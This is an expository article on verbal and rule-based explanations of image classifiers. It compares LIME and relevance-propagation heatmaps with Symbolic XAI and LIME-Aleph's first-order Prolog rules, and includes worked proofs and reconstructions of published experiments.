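# Verbal explanations of image classifications that use relations, recursion and negation

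## Image classifiers, heatmaps and explanations in words

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a class, such as "tower" or "house". A verbal explanation is a sentence, or a rule that a person can read as a sentence, that states why the classifier chose that class. Ute Schmid's 2018 paper *Inductive Programming as Approach to Comprehensible Machine Learning* gives three examples of what such sentences could convey. A picture shows an iron-age grave because one stone circle lies within another. A picture shows a correct Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a stack of disks, because the largest disk is at the bottom and each disk above it is smaller than the one below. A picture shows a peaceful person because they are holding a flower and not a weapon.

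The grave sentence depends on a relation, because "within" holds between two circles and is not a property of either one. The Hanoi sentence depends on recursion, because the same comparison applies from each disk to the next, so one short sentence covers a tower of three disks or thirty. The sentence about the peaceful person depends on negation, because the weapon it mentions is missing from the picture. Schmid used the three sentences to support the claim that highlighting can convey only a conjunction of separate pieces of information, while words can also convey relations, recursion and negation. Her group at the University of Bamberg has built much of its later work on this claim. The sentences are illustrations, and Schmid's paper reports no classifier that sorted such pictures and no program that wrote the explanations.

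### From pixels to a heatmap

Most of the classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks. The input is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the strengths of red, green and blue. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) uses images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The first layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, giving a high value wherever a certain local pattern occurs. The paper's network has two of these layers, with 16 filters each. Two further layers, of 256 and 128 units, combine the values from the whole image, and the output is a score for the class. Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels on example images.

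Larger networks output a score for each of many classes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave a photograph to Google's Inception network, which returned 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". These scores do not show which parts of the photograph produced them. The usual remedy is a heatmap, a picture that marks how strongly each region counted for or against a classification. In the heatmaps of *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, red pixels count for the class and blue pixels count against it.

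One way to obtain this information is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It needs no access to the inside of the classifier, only the ability to feed in images and read off scores. LIME first cuts the image into superpixels, connected patches that it treats as units. It then makes many altered copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and records the classifier's score for every copy. To these scores it fits a linear model, which gives each superpixel a weight and predicts the score of a copy by adding up the weights of the patches that are still visible. The fit minimises the sum

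Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

over all copies. Here f(z) is the classifier's score for the copy z, z′ is the row of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible, and g(z′) is the linear model's prediction. The factor π(z) shrinks as a copy departs further from the original, so that near copies count most. LIME also limits how many superpixels may have a weight other than zero (ten in the guitar example), because nobody can take in hundreds of weights. A patch with a positive weight raised the score for the class. In the photograph, the highlighted fretboard made it clear why the network had taken an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

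Highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a classification can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlighting. Before seeing the highlighting, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so seeing the pictures again may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it. When a classifier relies on a region that should not matter, highlighting that region provides nearly all the explanation people need.

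LIME has known weaknesses. The copies are a random sample, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves named two limits. If the classifier's behaviour is far from linear even near the image being explained, no linear model will describe it well. A list of present and absent patches also cannot explain why a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

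*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses the inside of the network instead. It passes the output score backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. In the basic scheme, each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel values add up to the score, with positive values as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it. A constant total does not guarantee a meaningful heatmap. Bach and colleagues constructed a scheme that keeps the total constant but gives every input the same sign, which is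 implausible for many classification problems.

### Local and global explanations, surrogates and readable models

Both methods give local explanations, meaning that each heatmap concerns one decision about one image. A global explanation covers how the classifier treats a whole class. Local explanations don't automatically provide a global one because, as Ribeiro and colleagues noted, a feature can matter in one case and hardly at all across the class, or the other way round. They proposed to approach the global view by showing users a varied selection of local explanations. This is straightforward for text, because the same word appears in many documents. But a superpixel belongs to a single image, and they left open how to match it with patches in other images. A rule about noses or windows avoids this difficulty, provided that something can first find the noses and windows. *Expressive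 Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) uses such rules to give a global explanation.

*Learning Expressive First Order Rules* (Finzel, 2019) distinguishes three levels of explanation that a learned set of rules can provide. The whole set describes the class, a single rule describes a subgroup within it, and the proof that an example satisfies a rule explains that one case.

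LIME's linear model is a surrogate, a simpler model trained to reproduce the classifier's outputs. A surrogate can be wrong about the classifier because it is a separate model that matches the classifier on only most of the cases tried. A small decision tree, by contrast, is readable by design, and whoever follows its branches is following the decision procedure itself. Schmid concedes, however, that readable models based on rules are brittle, cope badly with noisy data and have trouble expressing complex non-linear boundaries. She therefore favours hybrids of the two kinds of method. In the hybrids relevant here, the network classifies the images and a learned set of rules serves as its surrogate.

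### How to read a rule

The rules are written in the notation of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Rabold and colleagues give this example for pictures of coloured blocks:

```
stack(Stack) :- contains(Block1, Stack),
                contains(Block2, Stack),
                on(Block2, Block1).
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The part before it, the head, is the conclusion, and the part after it, the body, lists the conditions. A comma between conditions means "and". The words stack, contains and on are predicates, which name properties or relations. Words that start with a capital letter are variables, which can stand for any object, but each must stand for the same object throughout the rule. In English, the rule is that something is a stack if it contains two blocks and the second is on the first.

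To apply the rule, a program looks for objects that satisfy all the conditions at once. Suppose the recorded facts about an image e1 are contains(b1, e1), contains(b2, e1) and on(b2, b1). Substituting e1 for Stack, b1 for Block1 and b2 for Block2 makes every condition true, so e1 is a stack. If another image, e2, contains two blocks side by side, the first two conditions hold but the third fails, because the program finds no record that one block is on the other. The program treats every unrecorded fact as false, which is called the closed-world assumption.

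The order of the conditions does not affect the rule's meaning, but the order of the arguments inside the brackets does, and that order is set by convention. In the stack rule, the part comes before the whole. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid put the whole first, writing contains(Example, Part).

A rule of this kind is first-order because its variables allow it to describe objects and the relations between them. A table with one row per image and one column per feature cannot easily represent on(b2, b1), because it would need a column for every relation between every pair of blocks, and most of its cells would be empty.

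### How Aleph learns a rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that produces such rules. In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) describe its inputs as sets of positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, which holds the facts that the rules may use. The goal is to find rules that, together with the background knowledge, logically imply as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative examples as possible. ILP can learn rules from a few examples, sometimes from only one.

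The Bamberg group usually uses the ILP system Aleph (A Learning Engine for Proposing Hypotheses), which Ashwin Srinivasan developed. Its manual, available on the SWI-Prolog page for *aleph*, illustrates the procedure with ten toy trains, five of them eastbound. Aleph must find what distinguishes those five from the others.

1. **Selection.** Aleph picks one positive example, say the train east1. If no positive example is left, it stops.
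2. **Saturation.** It collects what the background knowledge implies about east1 into one long rule, with variables in place of most names: the train has a car, the car is short, the car is closed, and so on. This is the most specific rule that covers east1 within the limits that the user has set.
3. **Reduction.** It searches for a selection of these conditions that makes a better, more general rule. In the example the score is the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative ones. "Has a car" covers all ten trains and scores zero, and so does "has a short car". "Has a car that is short and closed" covers the five eastbound trains and no others, and scores five.
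4. **Cover removal.** Aleph keeps the best rule, removes the examples that it covers and returns to the first step. Here no eastbound train remains, and the result is a single rule:

```
eastbound(A) :- has_car(A, B), short(B), closed(B).
```

In this rule, the variable B ties "short" and "closed" to the same car, so a train with one short open car and one long closed car does not qualify.

Rabold and colleagues describe Aleph's third step, the search, as specific-to-general, while the manual describes it as general-to-specific. The manual's trace starts with "has a car" and adds conditions, which fits general-to-specific. The search takes these conditions from the long rule built in the saturation step and tries short combinations first.

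Before learning starts, the user limits what an explanation can contain by declaring which predicates may appear in a rule. If nobody supplies a predicate for "closed", no learned rule will mention closed cars, even if closed cars distinguish the trains. By default, Aleph also rejects rules with more than four literals, counting the head.

The loop works the same way wherever the labels come from. If people sorted the trains, the rule describes the trains. If Aleph instead receives a neural network's outputs as its positive and negative examples, the rule describes how the network sorts the trains, so ILP can be used to explain a classifier as well as to classify.

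### Expert systems and Michie's criterion

Explanations from rules are older than heatmaps. Expert systems drew conclusions from if-then rules that specialists supplied, and they could explain an answer by tracing the rules that led to it. Schmid presents verbal explanations of image classifications as similar to this early work. However, an expert system's trace could show that a rule applied without giving any reason to believe the rule. In 1983 William Clancey questioned whether a loose collection of if-then associations was an adequate record of expert knowledge once people other than its author had to modify it or teach from it.

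In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed judging machine learning by the comprehensibility of what it learned as well as the accuracy of its predictions, and he set out three criteria. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it also puts what it has learned into symbolic form. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has only studied the training data. Aleph's eastbound rule meets the strong criterion because it is symbolic, but testing the ultra-strong criterion requires a trial with human participants.

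## What a heatmap leaves unsaid

Schmid's claim that highlighting conveys only a conjunction became more specific in her group's later papers. In 2019 Rabold and colleagues listed three kinds of information that highlighting misses or captures only in part. By 2021 Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid had extended the list to five:

- Feature values: a highlighted eye does not show whether the classifier responded to tightened lids, which indicate pain, or to wide-open eyes, which indicate startle.
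- Quantification: a wheel rim may pass inspection because all the blowholes on its supporting parts are smaller than 0.5 mm. Highlighting every blowhole conveys neither "all" nor the size limit.
- Negation: in Schmid's example of the peaceful person, highlighting the flower leaves out the missing weapon.
- Relations: towers and bungalows both have windows, above each other in a tower and side by side in a bungalow. Highlighting the windows does not show that their arrangement decided the matter.
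- Recursion: a stone circle may have to contain a sequence of stones of increasing size, however many there are. Highlighting picks out the stones but not the sequence.

In their 2019 paper, Rabold and colleagues tie their objection to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a cooperative conversation try to be truthful, give as much information as needed, stay relevant, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity. They argue that highlighting cannot in general satisfy the last of these, the maxim of manner. A heatmap can be true and relevant and still fit several different explanations.

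Some of these gaps are harder to close than others. Writing "lids tightened" next to the highlighted eye could close the first. No such label helps with the tower, because "above" is not a property of any single window. The two papers illustrate the gaps without proving that they exist, but there is a short proof for relations.

### Two classifiers that removal cannot separate

If a heatmap highlights a green block and a blue block, it doesn't show whether the classification depended only on both blocks being present or also on how they were arranged.

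Suppose classifier 1 outputs 1 if an image contains a green block and a blue block, and 0 otherwise. Classifier 2 outputs 1 only if the green block is also to the left of the blue one. LIME explains a classification by greying out parts of the image and recording the classifier's outputs. If the image shows a green block to the left of a blue block on a plain background, both classifiers output 1 when both blocks are visible and 0 when either or both are greyed out. The classifiers disagree only about images that contain both blocks but in which green is not to the left of blue. Greying out never produces such an image because it doesn't move the blocks.

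LIME then fits a linear model to these outputs:

g = c + a · (green visible) + b · (blue visible)

If all four combinations count equally, the best value of a is the average output with the green block visible minus the average output with it hidden, which is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. By symmetry, b is also 0.5. The intercept c must make the average prediction equal the average output of 0.25, so it is −0.25. The model predicts 0.75 for the full image, 0.25 for each single block and −0.25 for the empty background. This fit is rough, and it is the same for both classifiers. Weighting the copies by their closeness to the original changes the numbers, but they are still the same for both classifiers.

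Shapes other than blocks can also produce weights of 0.5. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright enough. If the shape extends over p superpixels, and LIME weights near copies only slightly more than others, each of those superpixels receives a weight of about 1/2^(p−1), whatever the shape is. This gives 0.5 each for two superpixels and 0.25 each for three. Runs of LIME on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 altered copies per run, agreed with the formula. The paper rightly treats this result as reassuring, because the weight falls on the superpixels that matter. But it also means that a third classifier, which requires the two blocks at exactly these positions, would produce the same two weights as classifiers 1 and 2.

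The argument also holds without the linear model. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) class 26 methods, including LIME, as removal-based explanations, which measure the effect of removing groups of features. According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), every such explanation uses a set function, in effect a table of the model's behaviour for each set of features left in place. Classifiers 1 and 2 have the same table for this image, so any calculation on it gives the same result for both, apart from sampling noise.

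The proof applies only to explanations of a single image, because a method that averages over a whole dataset would also include images with green on the right. It also requires a neutral filler for the removed features. Some of the 26 methods instead use values drawn from other examples, which could put a new blue block to the left of the green one. LIME for images normally fills in a plain colour, and the occlusion method sets the removed pixels to zero.

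### Four languages of explanation

The proof concerns a limit of expressive power, the range of distinct conditions that a form of explanation can state. Ranked by expressive power, the lowest form is a weighted list of parts, which is what a heatmap over superpixels amounts to. The equal-weight fit from the block example shows how little such a list settles:

| Rule behind the output | Both visible | Green only | Blue only | Neither | Weights | Intercept |
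|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Green left of blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Green or blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half a point for each block | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

A heatmap shows the weights but not the intercept, so all four rules produce the same picture. Schmid's claim slightly overstates what highlighting can show, because two equally bright blocks do not establish that the classifier needed both.

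Showing the intercept and a cut-off of 0.5 would separate "and" from "or", but it would not help with "exactly one of the two". Under that rule, the score must exceed the cut-off when either block appears alone, but not when both or neither appear. No pair of weights can do this, because if each block alone raises the score above the cut-off, both weights are positive and the two blocks together raise it further. On an image with both blocks, the fit for this rule gives each block a weight of zero, although nothing else in the image matters.

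Propositional formulas, the next step up, join fixed statements with "and", "or" and "not", so they can express every combination of present and absent parts, including "exactly one". They lose the weights, so they don't show how strongly a part counted. They also treat each statement as a whole and can't refer separately to the objects or relations in it. "Window 3 is above window 7" can be one of the statements, but a formula about windows 3 and 7 of one photograph has no meaning for the next photograph.

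First-order rules use variables instead of window numbers, so "A is a window, B is a window and A is above B" can apply to any photograph. They can therefore express the relations that a heatmap leaves out. They can also set a condition on all blowholes, though Prolog has to express "all" through negation. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid therefore call for some subset of first-order logic. Recursive rules, the last step, add conditions on chains of any length, but the sequences in actual images may not require them.

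Finzel (2024), in *Human-Centered Explanations*, orders explanation methods differently, on an approximate scale that runs from single heatmaps through verbal explanations to dialogues that combine words and pictures. The scale isn't based on a formal measure, but unlike a ranking of logical languages, it shows that pictures can also become more expressive. A series of heatmaps that follows a face through a video ranks above a single heatmap because it shows change over time.

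### Three replies on behalf of highlighting

A heatmap is laid over the image, so anyone who sees two highlighted blocks can also see that the green one is on the left. Finzel grants that visualisations can provide the relevant information "at a glance", without the reader having to work through a sentence, and that highlighting may be enough for experts checking whether a model has found the structures they expect. For example, a pathologist who knows which tissue a tumour must invade to reach a given stage can see that relation in the image.

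The heatmap language that Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid describe partly supports this reply. It has two predicates, contains and at_position, and a viewer can work out every spatial relation in the image from the positions. But the heatmap doesn't show which relation affected the output. The green block may also be higher than the blue one, nearer the edge and the same size. The pathologist chooses one relation by assuming that the classifier relies on the same one as pathologists do. That assumption will often be correct, but an explanation is supposed to check it. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier, which relied on snow, shows that it can be wrong.

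The proof does not cover gradient methods, because they do not remove anything from the image. A gradient measures how the score changes when a pixel's value changes very slightly, and calculating it normally requires access to the network. Covert and colleagues treat such methods as a separate family. Trained networks give graded scores, and two networks that agree on every greyed-out copy may still have different gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation uses the values inside the network, so its heatmaps can differ between two networks even when their outputs agree.

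It is doubtful that this helps much with relations. A very small change in pixel values cannot move a block across the image. If two classifiers give the same score to every image with green on the left, they also have the same gradient at each such image, so the gradient cannot show whether a classifier uses "and" or "left of". For trained networks the evidence is mixed. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME's five highest-weighted superpixels with the five that rank highest under integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path between the image and a blanked version of it. The number of shared superpixels, divided by the number that appeared in either list, was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for the much larger InceptionV3, where chance would give about 0.05. So in large networks, gradients do pick out something that LIME does not. But the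 viewer still sees one number per pixel, with no key to which pattern of numbers would mean "left of".

The third reply is that methods can score pairs of regions as well as single ones. For two parts, the simplest interaction score is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

The interaction score is 1 for "green and blue", −1 for "green or blue" and 0 for the rule that gives half a point for each block. It therefore improves on the heatmap by distinguishing three rules that had identical weights in the table. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) applies such scores to image classifiers by masking the rest of the image, and *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) extends them to larger groups.

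When an image has more than two parts, the score for a pair depends on which other parts are visible, so a method has to specify how to average over the cases. For single features, a short list of natural requirements leaves only one possible score, but *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the same requirements, extended to interactions, leave more than one. Averaging can also cancel interactions out. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the example of majority voting, where features interact but the Shapley interaction index, a common choice, is zero for every pair. Suppose an image has three parts, and the output is 1 if at least two are visible and 0 otherwise. With the third part hidden, the score for a pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With the third part visible, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the average is 0.

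The choice of average does not affect the relational gap, however. "Green left of blue" has an interaction score of 1, the same as "green and blue", because both scores are calculated from the same four outputs. A high score shows that two regions matter together, but not how they have to be arranged. A gradient-based version called Integrated Hessians does not remove parts, so the proof does not cover it, but it also gives a pair a number without naming a relation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey that covers this method, notes that neurons can be scored instead of inputs. If a neuron responded to "green left of blue", scoring it would reveal the relation, but only once someone had established what the neuron responds to.

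### Symbolic XAI

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) takes the third reply further than any other work discussed here. Its method scores logical formulas, such as "mouth and not eyes", by how much they contribute to a network's output.

It first divides the output into terms that add up to the full score, with one term for every set of parts. The term for a single part is the output when only that part is visible. The term for a pair is the output for the pair minus the two single terms, and so on for larger sets, with the output for a blank input taken as zero. For the block image and the rule "green and blue", the terms are 0 for green, 0 for blue and 1 for the pair. For "green or blue", they are 1, 1 and −1. Another way to get the terms is to use an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces relevance along paths through the network. The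 term for a set is the total relevance of all paths that touch every part in that set and no others.

The method then checks which sets satisfy the formula and adds up their terms:

A(q) = Σ η(L) · μ(L) · λ(L, q)

Here μ(L) is the term for the set L, and λ(L, q) is 1 if the formula q is true of L and 0 otherwise. The factor η(L) is an optional weight, equal to 1 in the simplest version. "Green and not blue" is true only of sets that include the green block but not the blue one, so it scores 0 under the rule "green and blue" and 1 under "green or blue". Since "and" and "not" can express every propositional formula, the method can in principle score any of them. Earlier methods of this kind handled "and", or both "and" and "or", but none handled "not".

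If the user has no formula in mind, the method searches for the one whose pattern of true and false sets correlates best with the terms. The obstacle is the number of sets, since Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs had about 60 superpixels on average, and 60 superpixels form more than 10^18 sets. In practice, Schnake and colleagues calculate terms only for sets of at most four features, which would still leave over 500,000 sets for such a photograph.

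Their image experiment avoids the problem by dividing each picture into three parts: the eyes, the mouth and the rest. The classifier was a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They had trained it to recognise seven facial expressions with about 90% accuracy. In their two example faces, "eyes and mouth" contributed little. "Mouth and not eyes" mattered more for the happy face, and "eyes and not mouth" for the sad one. Over a larger set of images, the mouth pattern held, but the eye pattern was somewhat weaker. An ordinary heatmap of the same faces marked both areas but did not show that they worked separately.

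The formulas need careful reading, though, because "mouth and not eyes" includes the set of the mouth together with the rest of the picture. In one face that Schnake and colleagues break down, the largest terms are for that set and for the rest alone, so the mouth seems to count mainly in the context of the whole face.

One experiment used film-review sentences of the form "A but B", such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so", in which B carries the sentiment of the whole. For 36 sentences, the researchers searched for the best formula, which required words from B in 83.9% of cases and the absence of words from A in 93.5%. They concluded that the network relies on whatever follows "but", and tested this on 410 sentences by deleting the rest. Accuracy fell from 84.63% to 84.39%, a difference of one sentence. This fits their conclusion well, although nearly equal accuracy does not prove that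 the network got the same sentences right both times.

However, none of the 36 formulas contains the general rule that the part after "but" decides. Each concerns whether particular words appear in one sentence, for example that "delightfully" does and "strange it is" doesn't. The rule depends on word order and applies to sentences of any content. The researchers worked it out themselves by comparing the formulas and stated it in English.

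### What remains of the claim

Symbolic XAI refutes the broadest version of Schmid's claim, that methods which score parts of an input cannot express more than a conjunction. Such methods can distinguish "and" from "or", and they can measure what one part contributes when another is missing. But this measurement covers only some kinds of negation. For "not eyes", the method leaves eyes that are in the photograph out of its calculation. A weapon that was never in the photograph has no pixels, so it cannot be one of the parts the method scores.

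The method still cannot express relations, because it assigns its terms to sets, and a set does not record how its members are arranged. Green and blue form the same set whichever is on the left. This is also true of the version based on relevance propagation, which removes nothing. Formulas tied to the parts of a single image also cannot express conditions on all objects of a kind or on sequences of any length. The claim therefore holds for relations, quantification and recursion. It holds for negation when the absent object was never in the image, while feature values only ever required an added label.

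The remaining claim is about what an explanation can state, not whether the statement is true of the classifier. A first-order rule can name the relation "left of" and still be wrong about the network, and a score for "green and blue" can be correct even though it omits that relation. *Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models*, an account of Symbolic XAI by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind it, argues that if-then rules fitted to a network's outputs only mimic its decisions and do not reveal how it works. In the abstract of the 2025 version of their paper, Schnake and colleagues likewise write that rule-based explanations are expressive but often fail to capture the decision process faithfully.

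Pictures can also distinguish the two classifiers. Swapping the two blocks leaves classifier 1's output at 1 but changes classifier 2's to 0, which a viewer could see from two pictures with the outputs written underneath. But the swap also moves each block to a new position, so classifier 2's outputs also fit a classifier that requires a green block in the left half of the image and ignores the blue one. Ruling that out takes more altered images, and a rule that states what the images with an output of 1 have in common.

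## Learning a rule for one image by swapping its parts

LIME-Aleph, the method in Rabold, Deininger and colleagues' 2019 paper, explains a classifier's decision about a single image and needs only the classifier's outputs. LIME finds the parts of the image that matter to the decision, and the method swaps them in pairs to make altered images. Aleph then looks for a rule that separates the altered images that stay in the class from those that don't.

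### The procedure

Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, his doctoral dissertation, describes how the method works:

1. LIME gives every superpixel a weight. The program keeps the k superpixels whose weights are furthest from zero, including strongly negative ones, because moving a part that counts against the class may also change the classification.
2. For each superpixel that it keeps, the program averages the colour of the pixels and finds the nearest colour in a list of named colours. This produces facts such as has_color(p1, green).
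3. The program compares the positions of these superpixels and records which relations hold between them. In the experiments the relations were left_of, right_of, top_of, bottom_of, on and under. Here "on" means directly on top, while "top_of" means anywhere above.
4. For each recorded relation, the program makes a copy of the image in which the two superpixels have changed places, and it reverses the relation in the recorded facts as well. If p1 was to the left of p2, then p2 is now to the left of p1.
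5. The classifier scores every copy. A copy that reaches a chosen threshold becomes a positive example and any other copy becomes a negative one. The original image joins the positive examples.
6. Aleph learns a rule from these examples and the recorded facts.

The fourth step produces the image that greying out never can, with the two blocks in the opposite order.

### Green to the left of blue

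The 2019 experiments used small images with coloured blocks on a red background. The blocks sit in a grid of 8 by 8 cells, and the researchers used these cells as the superpixels. They trained the small network described earlier to recognise images in which a green block is to the left of a blue one, and it classified 93.47% of the validation images correctly. For an image in this class, they set k to 3 and the threshold to 0.8, which gave Aleph three positive and four negative examples. With more readable variable names, the rule that Aleph learned is:

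```
concept(Image) :- contains(Part1, Image), has_color(Part1, green),
                  contains(Part2, Image), has_color(Part2, blue),
                  left_of(Part1, Part2).
```

In words, the rule is "An image belongs to the class if it contains a green part and a blue part, and the green part is to the left of the blue part." The researchers had trained the network to recognise exactly this condition. For a second image, Rabold reports the same rule with its conditions in a different order.

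Since k was 3 and only two blocks mattered, the method also kept an empty background cell. Rabold notes that Aleph left this irrelevant cell out of the rule. But the cell was probably useful, because it made it necessary to mention blue. With only the two blocks, there would be two pictures, one in each order, and the shorter rule "a green part is to the left of another part" would separate them perfectly.

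The number of examples also overstates the number of pictures. Three cells form three pairs, so single swaps can produce only three new pictures. The method makes one copy per relation, though, and two cells in the same row have two relations, left_of and right_of. That makes six copies, or seven examples with the original, which is the number in the paper. If the empty cell was to the right of the blue block, the examples would have been these:

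| Cells from left to right | Parts swapped | Examples | In the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, blue, empty | none | 1 | yes |
| green, empty, blue | blue and empty | 2 | yes |
| blue, green, empty | green and blue | 2 | no |
| empty, blue, green | green and empty | 2 | no |

This reconstruction gives the reported three positive and four negative examples. (An empty cell to the left of the green block would give the same totals, but one between the blocks would give five and two.)

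All four pictures also fit a classifier that ignores the blue block and checks whether the leftmost of the three cells is green, so the swaps do not distinguish a relation from a position. Aleph could not have learned the rule about position, because its predicates covered colours and relations but not positions. The correct rule therefore depended partly on the researchers' choice of predicates. Keeping a fourth cell, with an empty one on each side of the pair, would have helped. Each block could then move without changing the order, and the order could change while one block stayed in place, so no condition on a single block's position would fit all the pictures.

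The rule also cannot describe the network on every image, because a network with 93.47% accuracy disagrees with "green left of blue" on about one validation image in fifteen. This is not a fault in an explanation of one image, but it means that a rule can match the intended definition without fully matching the network.

### Why the tower rules are too general

The second experiment used a more complex class. A tower has a blue block at the bottom, with a green block and a cyan block stacked directly on it in either order. The network's validation accuracy was 98.70%. With k set to 3, Aleph learned:

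```
concept(Image) :- contains(Part1, Image), has_color(Part1, cyan),
                  contains(Part2, Image), on(Part1, Part2).
```

In words, an image is a tower if a cyan part is directly on top of another part. With k set to 4, the result was:

```
concept(Image) :- contains(Part1, Image), has_color(Part1, cyan),
                  contains(Part2, Image), has_color(Part2, blue),
                  top_of(Part1, Part2).
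```

This requires a cyan part to be somewhere above a blue part. Both conditions hold for every tower, but also for many images that are not towers. Neither rule includes the green block.

The 2019 paper reports five positive examples, six negative ones and an accuracy of 81.82%, which is nine out of eleven. These numbers can be reconstructed too. In a stack of three blocks, each pair of neighbours has four relations (top_of, bottom_of, on and under), while the top and bottom blocks have only top_of and bottom_of. That makes ten copies and the original. Suppose that the original tower was blue, cyan and green from the bottom up, and that the network classified every copy correctly:

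| Blocks from bottom to top | Examples | Tower | Cyan directly on another part |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, cyan, green | 1 | yes | yes |
| blue, green, cyan | 4 | yes | yes |
| cyan, blue, green | 4 | no | no |
| green, cyan, blue | 2 | no | yes |

The table has five positive and six negative examples. As reported, the rule for k = 3 misclassifies two of them, which are the same picture counted twice.

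The table also shows why the rules leave so much out. Every picture contains one blue, one cyan and one green block, stacked without a gap. A condition such as "there is a green block" is true of all eleven examples, so it doesn't help separate towers from the rest, and Aleph leaves it out. Swapping the blocks never removes one, so the procedure can show that their order matters but not that all three are required. LIME's greyed-out copies contain that information, but the method uses them only to choose the parts.

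A complete definition would also be long, requiring one rule for a tower with cyan in the middle and another for a tower with green in the middle, each with nine literals, counting the head. Aleph would not select such rules over a short one that does equally well on the examples.

The rule that Aleph learned with k = 4, "cyan somewhere above blue", classifies every row in the table correctly, so Aleph could have done better with k = 3 than it did. It may have missed this rule because its search was limited, or the reconstruction may be missing something.

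Setting k to 4 should have helped with the green block. If the fourth part is an empty cell, swapping it with the green block takes green out of the stack. The result is no longer a tower, but cyan is still above blue, and the learned rule wrongly accepts it. As Rabold suggests, the two rules together give a clearer picture, because one establishes that cyan is not the foundation and the other that blue is below it. However, a stack of just a cyan block on a blue block satisfies both rules. He concludes that finding suitable settings is still an open problem.

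*Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (2018) defines a "locally consistent" explanation as one that covers every neighbouring example that the model puts in the class and none that the model leaves out. The tower rule, with an accuracy of 81.82%, fails this standard. If the reconstruction above is right, the rule for green and blue meets it, but that rule has only four different pictures to be consistent with.

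### Comparing an image with others of its kind

Swapping produces few pictures because everything comes from a single image. An earlier study, *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2018), used other images of the same kind instead. A program drew sparse black-and-white pictures of imaginary ancient graves. It chose the properties of each grave before drawing it, so the visual concepts were defined by hand and did not have to be found in the pixels. The rules that defined an iron-age grave also supplied the classifications, in place of a trained classifier, so the study tested whether Aleph could recover known rules.

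Each grave was narrow or round, had many stones or few, had thick or normal corner stones, and faced north or west. Iron-age graves had at least two of these three properties: a narrow shape, thick corner stones and a north-facing direction. All other graves were Viking. To explain one iron-age grave, the researchers gave Aleph that grave, nine other iron-age graves and ten Viking graves.

They also changed how Aleph scores a rule, so that graves similar to the one in question count for more. Rabold gives the new function, in which a lower cost is better:

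cost = Σ c(e) over covered negative examples − Σ c(e) over covered positive examples

c(e) = 1 / (1 + d(e))²

Here d(e) is the distance between the picture e and the picture being explained. A picture at distance 0 has weight 1, one at distance 1 has weight 1/4, and one at distance 3 has weight 1/16. The idea comes from LIME, which also gives closer copies more weight.

Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel can exaggerate the distance between them. If a thin outline moves by a few pixels, it no longer overlaps with its original position, and two nearly identical graves seem far apart. The researchers reduced this problem by shrinking the pictures before comparing them.

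For a grave that was narrow, thick and north-facing with few stones, Aleph learned only that a grave is from the iron age if it faces north. The three relevant properties can combine in eight ways, and this rule classifies six of them correctly. For a grave that differed only in having many stones, Aleph added a second rule, "narrow and thick", and the two rules together classify seven correctly. A local rule may be simpler than the full definition if it holds for similar graves, but the difference between these results probably came from which other graves Aleph was given, because the number of stones is not part of the definition.

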